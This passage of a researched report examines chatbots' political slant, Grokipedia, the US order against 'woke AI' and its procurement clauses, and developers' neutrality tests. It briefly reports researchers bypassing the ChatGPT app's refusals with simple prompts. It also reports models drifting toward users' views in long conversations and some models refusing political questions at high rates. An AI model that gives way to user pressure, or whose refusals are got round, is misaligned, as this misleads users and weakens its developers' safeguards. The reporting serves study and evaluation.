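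*Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) explains that Convovo's researchers required the models to give a single name and forbade hedging. Under those rules, a model with only a slight preference for one party could choose that party in almost every race. The 92 percent for Grok and the 97 percent of answers in which GPT chose the Democrat therefore measure how consistent the preferences are, not how strong. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT users don't get such answers because the app declines the question. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, said that simple prompts got around the apps' refusals and produced much the same recommendations.

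Without web search, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of 30 races, while Grok almost stopped choosing. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is largely in its weights and that Grok's comes from what it searches for and where. With search on, Grok cited a conservative Christian voting guide in 39 percent of its answers, X in 41 percent and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. It searched more often about immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT searched more often about health care and abortion.

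So efforts to change Grok's sources may have affected its politics more than any attempt to change its opinions directly. But 30 races is a small sample, and the hidden text in Grok's requests could have included instructions about which sources to search. Tests of Grok without web access may show a fairly ordinary model, while people who use it with search get much more conservative answers.

### Grokipedia

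xAI has also produced a source of its own. It launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk had long attacked Wikipedia as "Wokepedia". Other researchers whom Vlahos and colleagues cite call Grokipedia a "synthetic derivative" of Wikipedia, so even this attempt at an alternative started largely from a source that rivals also use.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) is the most detailed measurement of Grokipedia's politics. It compares biographies of American politicians in Grokipedia and Wikipedia. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. An article's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. For example, Wikipedia reported only that Ohio's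 governor, Mike DeWine, had signed a law restricting abortion, while Grokipedia's sentence about the signing began with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the Grokipedia sentence's author supported conservatives close to 1.

In February 2026, Grokipedia's article leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 percent of 572 Republicans, but for only 53 percent of 590 Democrats. To explain the difference, Koch and Posztos used a score based on votes in Congress that runs roughly from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). For the 1,022 politicians who had one in November, the average difference between the two encyclopedias was:

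shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

A Republican with a score of 0.5 shifts 0.18 to the right. The line crosses zero at a score of about −0.3, so Grokipedia tends to move Democrats who are more liberal than this to the left and more moderate Democrats to the right. Koch and Posztos conclude that it stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. They also found no extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily.

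The 0.067 in the formula means that a politician exactly in the middle still gets a more conservative article than on Wikipedia. "Favouring" may be too strong a word, because Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't reliably distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's views. Vlahos and colleagues did find favouritism in their AI judges' ratings of politicians from around the world. Grokipedia was more positive about economically right-wing politicians and more negative about socially liberal ones. The two studies measured different things, since an article can sound as if a liberal wrote it and still be unflattering.

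xAI may not have intended the stretching. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, and they can't say whether other companies' models would do the same. When Vlahos and colleagues used Grok as a judge, it rated Grokipedia slightly more biased than Wikipedia, the encyclopedia Musk wanted to replace, with an average bias of 0.42 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2.

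Grokipedia may spread Grok's norms further than the chatbot does. According to Koch and Posztos, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so people who have never used the chatbot may already be reading answers based on text Grok wrote.

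## The US order against "woke AI" and its contract terms

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. It sets conditions only on the language models that federal agencies buy, whereas Chinese law covers every public chatbot in mainland China. Some critics still expect the order to change public chatbots, because companies want federal business and may not want to maintain two sets of political norms.

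### What the order requires

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) claims that ideological agendas built into models distort their output. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "one of the most pervasive and destructive" of these ideologies and gives three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings and America's founders in images. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for other races. A third said that a user shouldn't "misgender" anyone, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

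Agencies may buy only models developed in accordance with two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and admits uncertainty when reliable information is missing or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developers don't intentionally build partisan judgements into its output, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

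The exception for visible judgements allows more slant than the order's title suggests. Vendors may comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A company could apparently sell an agency a conservative or progressive model, as long as users could easily find out about the slant. Disclosure doesn't excuse false answers, because the truth-seeking principle has no such exception.

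The rule for developers also covers only what they do intentionally. A developer wouldn't obviously break it if their model picked up a political lean from ordinary web text, as Ceron and colleagues' results suggest many models do.

The order binds executive departments, the military, independent agencies and corporations that the government wholly owns. It does not cover Congress, the courts or the states, and it allows exceptions for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence. It gives nobody a right to sue, even a citizen who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot. The order also calls for restraint in regulating how models sold on the private market work.

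### The documents a vendor must supply

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, had 120 days to turn the order into guidance and took 141. Its memorandum M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), came out on December 11. Agencies must request four things from anyone who wants to sell them a language model:

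- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- tutorials or other guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

Large developers already produce most of this for their ordinary customers, though not always promptly. xAI first released Grok 4 without a system card, according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026).

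An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask about any training done abroad and any changes the developer made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government. That last request would reveal Chinese censorship, but it also covers changes made to comply with a US state's law. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where they can.

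OMB's memo sets no passing score and leaves each agency to decide whether a vendor's documents show enough neutrality, whereas China's standard specifies what share of test questions a model must answer safely. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's alert, notes that the guidance doesn't prohibit any particular model. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* found that the guidance read more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts, and that "woke" appeared only in the order's name.

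Agencies had to put the principles into new solicitations immediately and update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. They should revise existing contracts "to the extent practicable" before extending them. The memo expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

The memo exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them anyway. It also does not cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own paperwork. An agency that gets a model under a free, open-source licence only has to do its own checks. OMB also expects neutrality to matter less than truthfulness for some tools, such as one that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

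### How agencies wrote the principles into contracts

The Department of Energy issued its contract clause on May 8, 2026, eight weeks after OMB's deadline. The clause, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), requires contractors to ensure that a model's default answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This is stricter than the order because it applies even to slant the developer didn't intend. The clause also has no exception for slant that users can see, although the letter introducing it mentions one.

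Most chatbots would fail this test if an official took it literally. In IssueBench, every model leaned consistently one way on most issues, even when the prompt was neutral. One of the issues was white supremacy, and no agency would want a vendor to make its model neutral on that.

The contractor must test the model for bias, for example with pairs of prompts that are identical except for the political side they take, and repeat the test every year. It must also give advance notice of changes to training data or safety policies that are likely to affect neutrality. The clause doesn't apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

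The General Services Administration (GSA) matters more because it negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use. It published a first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026 and a second in June. Two law firms compared the drafts, Jenner & Block in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) and Crowell & Moring in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The version now in force took effect on October 19, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes its main terms.

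| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | Ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers accurate and objective |
| Ideology named as an example | DEI | None | None |
| Government testing | At any time, with secret benchmarks | The same, but GSA must explain an adverse decision | At any time, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
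| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs the vendor may owe | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

The June draft was the strictest about neutrality. It listed ways a slant could enter a model's answers, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents a model retrieves. Under it, a vendor could no longer excuse a slanted model by showing that it had made a normal commercial effort.

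*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, whose software lets agencies use other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. A contractors' coalition wrote that such companies "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The chipmaker Nvidia worried that duties could fall on publishers of open models, who may never have dealt with the government.

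GSA conceded much of this. The October clause no longer sets out the two principles or bans partisan judgements, although a vendor must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the cuts with ‘Hallelujah’ (Will, 2026). She noted that GSA's options were limited because the executive order still requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles. An agency that buys through GSA will presumably have to add the missing terms itself.

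The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't apply to a model that a contractor uses only internally. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a vendor must report a material violation within 72 hours and a change that materially increases bias within seven days. GSA planned to add the clause to its main set of government-wide contracts on November 6, with formal rulemaking to follow.

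The Pentagon took longer than the Department of Energy. Its guidance is dated October 20, 2026, more than seven months after OMB's deadline (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). In the memo, procurement official John Tenaglia states that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory. The memo provides three templates: a form for choosing which documents to request, wording for solicitations and wording for contracts. Military buyers may adapt the language to the risk of each purchase, so two Pentagon offices could impose different duties on the same vendor.

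### Who checks, and what a failure costs

Vendors do much of the checking themselves. The Department of Energy's contractors run their own bias tests and provide a summary on request. OMB's memo M-26-04 also lets agencies ask for the results of vendors' own tests. Hickok, who works for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that this leaves testing to companies that profit from a good result and can tune a model to popular benchmarks. An OMB memo of April 2025 required independent evaluation when agencies bought AI, but M-26-04 doesn't repeat the requirement for language models.

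Hickok also complains that reports of bad answers usually go only to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them. OMB's memo partly addresses this by requiring agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations, but the public still doesn't see the reports.

The government has the means to run its own tests. GSA's platform USAi lets agencies compare models before buying them, and GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, said in September 2025 that the platform measured bias, according to FedScoop (2025). CAISI, the government centre that also tests Chinese models, has agreed to help, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. But no summary in NIST's list of the centre's publications mentions a test of an American model against the two principles. In May 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs advertised for a contractor to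 help ensure that its AI complied, according to the listing *AI & Unbiased AI Compliance Services* (2026).

A vendor that fails a check normally gets a chance to fix the problem. Under the order, it must pay for removing its model only if the agency ends the contract after "a reasonable period to cure". OMB's memo reserves termination for vendors that refuse to correct a violation. The Department of Energy can also withhold payment, switch off particular functions and record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluation, which other agencies may read before awarding a contract.

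A vendor's direct financial risk can be tiny. Hickok reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to provide Grok for $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI had a $1 deal. Under GSA's October cap, a vendor with a $1 order would owe at most 25 cents in decommissioning costs.

No agency appears to have refused or ended a contract on these grounds. An agency could have chosen another bidder without giving its reasons, so some refusals may not be public. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration hadn't yet imposed any.

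A coalition that included Hickok's organisation warned OMB that buying or using Grok violated the order, citing the chatbot's claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and statements that appeared to question the Holocaust death toll. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform that more than 3 million military and civilian staff can access. xAI's contract predates OMB's memo and runs for 18 months, until about March 2027, so the new terms may not apply to it until then. OpenAI's $1 deal was due to end in August 2026, and any new purchase order after that should include the new terms.

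### Whether the order reaches public chatbots

One argument is that the order also affects the chatbots the public uses, because federal business is too valuable to lose and a developer uses the same underlying model for agencies and the public. Unable to tell exactly what the terms forbid, the developer would be cautious with everyone's version, especially if it feared that an unfriendly administration could hurt it in other ways.

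Revenue from federal contracts is, on its own, a weak reason for companies to change a public product. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract was worth at most about 2 percent of a year's revenue, and the $1 deals bring in almost nothing. But companies that charge almost nothing for a product usually expect to gain from it later, and federal agencies reported more than twice as much use of AI in 2024 as in 2023, according to GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026). The companies' commitment has limits, since some warned that GSA's draft terms might force them to sell to agencies outside GSA's contracts.

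A company can give customers different answers while using the same underlying model. The order refers to how developers build a model, and the June draft mentioned training data, which would be expensive to vary for one customer. But a vendor can probably satisfy an agency by adding a paragraph about neutrality to the agency's system prompt. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer found that such an instruction made answers seem less biased to Americans. GSA's March draft would have tested systems "as deployed and configured for government users", so the tests would have included the effect of such a prompt. Anthropic already had separate models for national security agencies before the order. Hickok points out that the public can't see what the government's versions contain, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a company had added an instruction like this.

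The terms are vague. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations objected that GSA's June draft invoked "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how developers should implement or measure them. Vague rules give Chinese companies a reason to block far more than the law requires, because the regulator can shut a service down. An American vendor has less reason to be so cautious, because it can usually wait for an agency to complain and then fix the problem.

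The US also has no list of forbidden subjects. A cautious vendor would probably make its model hedge more and present both sides, which would lose it little public approval. Stray and colleagues found that Americans approved of balanced answers almost as much as answers from their own side. If public chatbots become more balanced, it will be hard to tell whether the order or customer preferences caused the change.

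Fear of government disfavour is harder to dismiss. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that even the October clause left an official some room to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor". Axios described OMB's guidance as one attempt to make AI companies "fall in line". A company that feared disfavour might change its public chatbot without any agency asking, and would have little reason to announce why.

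The administration has severely punished one AI supplier, Anthropic, but over limits on how its models could be used, not over political slant. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, with the majority accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next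 Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November. GSA's March draft clause followed the break with Anthropic, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted. It would have barred a model from refusing government requests because of its maker's own policies, but GSA dropped that rule in June.

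Other developers may well have concluded that a quarrel with the administration can lose a company far more than one contract. But xAI kept its federal business despite a detailed complaint about Grok. Neither case shows that a company changed its public chatbot because of the order. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their models' political bias within months of the order, but agencies can now request such tests, so the companies had a use for them even if they changed nothing else.

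### The dispute over what counts as bias

The order's supporters can point to real failures. The first example in the order closely resembles the Gemini images that embarrassed Google, and an agency that prepares teaching material can't use a tool that falsifies history. There is also evidence of a broader political lean, since the models that Röttger and colleagues tested were mostly closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. The government sets specifications for most of what it buys, and a rule against partisan judgements would also protect progressives from a model slanted against them.

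The examples are a poor guide to what federal employees would normally see. Two of the three concern images, while the order covers only language models. OMB later told agencies to apply its guidance to image tools too, where practicable. All three are striking individual cases, and the order gives no figures for how often such cases occur.

Critics reply that the order favours one ideology despite its stated neutrality. All its examples are of progressive bias, and DEI is the only dogma it names. David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, has described DEI as the order's main target, according to Axios. The order's account of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are subjects of academic research as well as political slogans. An official studying racial gaps in mortgage lending might need a model that can discuss both. If an agency treated any mention of them as ideological,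 it would conflict with the order's demand for scientific inquiry.

The wording has become more even-handed since then. OMB repeated the neutrality principle but left out the words "such as DEI", and GSA removed its own reference to DEI in June. Enforcement could still be one-sided, and the administration's tolerance of Grok gives critics some reason for suspicion.

Companies also worried that the order would penalise their efforts to prevent discrimination. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause*, on the March draft, warned that officials might treat tests for demographic bias as prohibited ideology, although state laws increasingly require such tests. At least one agency, the Department of Energy, has a clause that instead requires contractors to test for both demographic and ideological bias.

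The free-speech objection is that an administration could use purchasing to decide which opinions a model may express. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told Will that testing models for bias was hard to criticise, but that she didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared the phrase could become code for refusing to work with a company whose model produced something officials disliked. EPIC and its partners, including the EFF, warned that the June draft could lead developers to modify their models to suit an administration's political aims.

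Whether the terms are constitutional depends largely on whether they affect only the government's version of a model. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the programme. By that reasoning, the government could probably require a neutral system prompt for federal employees, but a contract that required a developer to change its public chatbot would be much easier to challenge. The case concerned grants, and a court might treat purchases differently. Informal pressure would be harder to challenge, because a company that changed its chatbot to keep the government's favour would have no contract term to object to and little wish to sue.

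## Whether the shared centre has moved since 2025

Chatbot companies were already working on political neutrality before the July 2025 order, and their published scores have improved since. These scores are weak evidence that chatbots' shared default positions have moved, because they mostly measure something else. Independent tests that repeated earlier questions have found little or no shared movement.

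### What developers did before and after the order

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Anthropic begins training Claude on character traits that include political balance |
| February 2025 | Anthropic begins reporting a political bias test for each new model |
| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 and announces that it is reducing left-leaning bias |
| July 23, 2025 | Trump signs the order |
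| October 9, 2025 | OpenAI publishes a test of political bias |
| November 13, 2025 | Anthropic publishes an automated version of its test and new neutrality instructions for Claude |

The order can't have caused the first three steps, although companies may have started preparing for Trump's policies as soon as he won the November 2024 election. The earliest date comes from Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published after the order, when the company had reason to stress how long it had cared about the subject.

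Meta was the most open about wanting to change its model's politics. It wrote that leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics (Axios, *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025). It also reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2 percent of questions on such topics, compared with 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and had a political lean comparable to Grok's (EMARKETER, *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions*).

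Llama didn't have to move far to the right to match Grok in April 2025. Rozado's 2024 tests had placed Grok left of centre, and xAI didn't write the prompts that pushed it rightwards until the summer of 2025. Llama may also have had less far to move than its rivals, since Axios noted that it already gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers. Experts cited in the same article thought Meta was catering to conservatives more than pursuing neutrality.

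### What the companies' own tests measure

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an angry liberal version to an angry conservative one. On family life, for example, the neutral version is "Are young moms happy?", while the angry conservative version asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. GPT-5 then scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

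- dismissing the user's political views
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. All the models did worst on angry questions, especially liberal ones.

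This improvement doesn't show whether OpenAI's models moved left or right. The score counts faults in both directions, so a model that stopped volunteering both liberal and conservative opinions would score better without changing its average position.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1 percent of responses were political, for example, up to 1 percent of those could be biased. Brookings objected that OpenAI had given little detail about its questions and no way to reproduce the test.

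Anthropic did publish its prompts and grading instructions. Its test contains 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political sides. One request might be for a persuasive essay supporting a Democratic health policy and the other for one supporting a Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing views.

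Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 percent. Anthropic considers these four scores too close to distinguish the models. GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Llama 4 66 percent. Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, 9 percent, although Meta had advertised one below 2 percent on its own questions.

Claude graded Claude's own answers, which could have biased the scores. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample, the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. Their standards differed somewhat. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude marked down pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive, while GPT-5 seems to have given such differences less weight.

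Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. The lack of a system prompt may have lowered GPT-5's score, though Gemini also lacked one and came first.

The more important limitation is that Anthropic's test mainly examines how a model treats requests that already take a side. A model could get full marks for writing equally good essays for and against a wealth tax, yet still say yes every time someone asks whether the country should have one. The shared centre consists of default answers like that one, so a model can score high for even-handedness and still lean strongly to one side.

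Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, and the refusal rate fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, the number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to 23. The score improved mostly on requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user of a position.

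People who use Anthropic's own app may not have noticed any difference. With the app's system prompt, which already asks for even-handedness, Fable 5.1 scored about the same as other recent Claude models. The 98.3 percent score can't be compared with the 94 percent from November 2025, because Anthropic has since updated the evaluation and the earlier run included the system prompt.

### The Washington Post test

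In June 2026 the Washington Post tested the kind of default answer that the companies' tests mostly leave out. It asked six models questions from Hall, Westwood and Grimmer's study of perceived slant, and limited each answer to 30 words. The reporters ran the questions repeatedly and sorted the answers by hand. Hall had told Stanford Graduate School of Business that earlier experiments based on political quizzes didn't really mimic how people use chatbots.

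| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers and Claude in 57 percent. GPT-5.5 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once and, according to The Decoder, supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on trans rights that matched Musk's public position. The Decoder took the match as a sign that someone had deliberately intervened on that topic.

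The original study had 30 questions, and all the percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers out of 30. If each question counts once, the gap between Claude and Grok is one question, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is 22 questions.

OpenAI responded that it couldn't replicate the results. Its objection deserves some weight, because other tests have made its models look very different.

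### Why GPT can look both slanted and neutral

Four tests of neutrality produced different rankings, except in one case where the ranking was the same, possibly by accident. The table shows Anthropic's test, the Post's, the Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues, and Vetto's long conversations.

| Company | Even-handed (Anthropic) | Only left-leaning arguments (Post) | Propositions with mostly neutral texts, of 107 (Sweden) | Conversations passed (Vetto) |
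|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% | 43 | 30% |
| xAI | 96% | 40% | 9 | 72% |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% | 31 | 57% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% | 77 | 34% |

The companies come in the same order in the first two columns, but three of Anthropic's scores are almost equal, so this isn't strong confirmation. In Sweden, OpenAI's model was the most neutral. Gemini ranked first in the Post's test but last in Vetto's.

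Different model versions explain some of the disagreement. The Post and Vetto tested GPT-5.5, while Bruinsma and colleagues tested the May 5, 2026 version of GPT Chat Latest, which OpenAI may have trained to be more balanced. But versions can't explain all of it, because three of the tests included Grok 4.3, which was the best at staying neutral in Vetto's conversations and the least neutral in the Swedish writing tasks.

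The length of the answers probably matters more. The Swedish study allowed 1,024 tokens, enough for several hundred words. A model that tends to answer first and add the other side afterwards has room to do so in an essay but not in 30 words. But Gemini usually fitted both sides into 30 words, so the limit doesn't force a model to choose one. And DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote mostly neutral texts on only 11 of the Swedish propositions, even with the longer limit. Extra length seems to increase balance only in models that already tend towards it.

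The tasks also differed. The Post asked political questions directly, while the Swedish study requested pieces of writing and scored whether they supported a proposition, not whether they leaned left. An essay arguing only in favour of deporting criminals would have counted as one-sided in the Swedish study but not as left-leaning in the Post's test.

Language is a less likely explanation for GPT, since Barmettler found GPT-5.4 almost perfectly consistent across languages, though only on yes-or-no votes and not in Swedish. A test of just eight combinations could settle the matter, with both GPT models answering the same questions in English and Swedish under limits of 30 and 300 words.

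Vetto's test examines how a model responds to sustained pressure, using conversations of 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user of known political views. The most common failure was drifting towards the user's views. A chatbot can therefore present both sides well at first and still give in after twenty messages, which neither the Post nor the Swedish study would have detected.

### Developers disagree about how to be neutral

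Most large American developers now say they want politically neutral chatbots, but they define neutrality differently. Metaxa and Engler point out that OpenAI aims mainly for "objectivity" and Anthropic for "even-handedness". Anthropic wants Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. Google restricted Gemini's answers about the American and Indian elections in 2024 and has since moved towards presenting both sides' views.

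The models differ most visibly in how often they decline to answer. When Barmettler gave models a short German summary of a referendum and asked them to vote, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 voted on all 48 proposals. Given the full official booklet, which includes arguments from both sides, Gemini refused only 13 percent of the time. OpenAI's test counts refusing a political question without good reason as bias, whereas Brookings suggests that training models to decline certain political questions may help reduce bias.

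A developer also has to decide how far customers can override its neutrality. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings that let users change ChatGPT's tone and how it presents information, but not the facts. Anthropic's standards for political even-handedness apply to its own platforms, but businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

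Developers thus now share neutrality as a stated norm, but their chatbots apply it differently. If every chatbot began to hedge, refuse and present both sides at the same rate, shared norms would have shifted even if no chatbot's average position had changed. The results from the Post and Sweden suggest that this hasn't happened.

### Neutral compared with what

One way to define a chatbot's neutrality is by how closely it matches public opinion. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) found a mismatch between ChatGPT's values and those of the average American. The Decoder made the same kind of comparison when it noted that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty although most Americans have supported it for decades. On this view, a chatbot that millions of people consult shouldn't pull them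 away from what they already think. But the public can be wrong about facts, and public opinion differs among the countries where a chatbot is sold.

Party positions are another useful yardstick because they cover many specific policies. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which several models answered a Danish election questionnaire. All of them landed at or left of the centre. In Sweden, Grok was practically as close to the centre-right Moderates as to the Social Democrats. These results depend on the country, since a model that favours public health insurance would be on the left in the United States but unremarkable in Denmark.

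Party positions also move. Suppose two parties stand at −1 and +1 on a left–right scale and a chatbot stands at 0. If the right-wing party moves to +2, the midpoint becomes 0.5, and the chatbot appears to lean left even though its answers have not changed.

Others would judge chatbots against expert consensus. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so asking for a conservative answer would mean treating facts as opinions. Metaxa and Engler warn that making models neutral could make them less truthful, and they doubt that neutrality is good for the public when misinformation is more common on the right. This argument is strongest for factual questions, such as whether vaccines work. Experts can estimate how much revenue a wealth tax would raise, but their expertise doesn't settle whether the tax is fair.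 Conservatives who believe that experts lean left also won't accept expert consensus as the standard.

Anthropic's test is based on equal treatment, so nobody has to decide which side is right, but someone still has to decide which questions have two legitimate sides. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, saying that conquest could strengthen the economy. Whether that answer counts as a success depends on whether every political question deserves two sides or international law has settled this one.

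Much of the dispute is about which mistake is worse. People who favour equal treatment fear that a few companies will steer the opinions of a vast number of users. People who favour expert consensus fear that chatbots will make false or indefensible claims look respectable. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that other measures might give quite different results.

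The choice of yardstick matters less for measuring change than for judging where chatbots stand. If a model is at x₁ in one year and x₂ in the next, and the yardstick stays at y, then:

(x₂ − y) − (x₁ − y) = x₂ − x₁

Researchers who disagree completely about what counts as neutral could still agree about whether chatbots have moved, provided they ask the same questions and score the answers in the same way. A fixed definition of neutral shifts earlier and later scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

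### What repeated tests have found

Few studies have repeated an earlier test in the same way. Brookings did, giving chatbots the quiz and instructions that Rozado had used in 2024. By autumn 2025 only Grok had clearly moved right, and on a second quiz, from Pew Research Center, even Grok came out as an "establishment liberal".

The comparison can't show whether the positions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had changed, because both repeatedly refused to answer. It also took place only a few months after the order, which left companies little time to train new models in response.

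Barmettler's Swiss questionnaire study covers a longer period, from January 2025 to March 2026, and compared 12 pairs of older and newer models. Six of the newer models had moved left and six had moved right, as one would expect if retraining changed each model's politics more or less at random.

But 12 pairs of old and new versions are too few to rule out a common trend. If three out of four new versions really moved in the same direction, a test of this size would detect it only about 39 percent of the time. Some of the models also date from before 2025, so not every pair shows what happened after the order.

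*Changing Tunes* reports the clearest sign of a shift, a small drift to the right, though the models' increased hedging may account for some of it.

Other comparisons are unsound because the studies used different methods. The Post asked the same questions in 2026 as Hall and his colleagues did in 2025, but in the earlier study ordinary Americans rated how slanted the answers felt, while the Post sorted the arguments itself and imposed a word limit. The Swedish study borrowed its tasks from IssueBench but changed the issues, the language and the classifier.

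The rightward move that Levy Yeyati and colleagues measured in English doesn't show whether the shared centre has moved since 2025 either, because it ended with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, more than a year before the order.

### Finding the cause of a change

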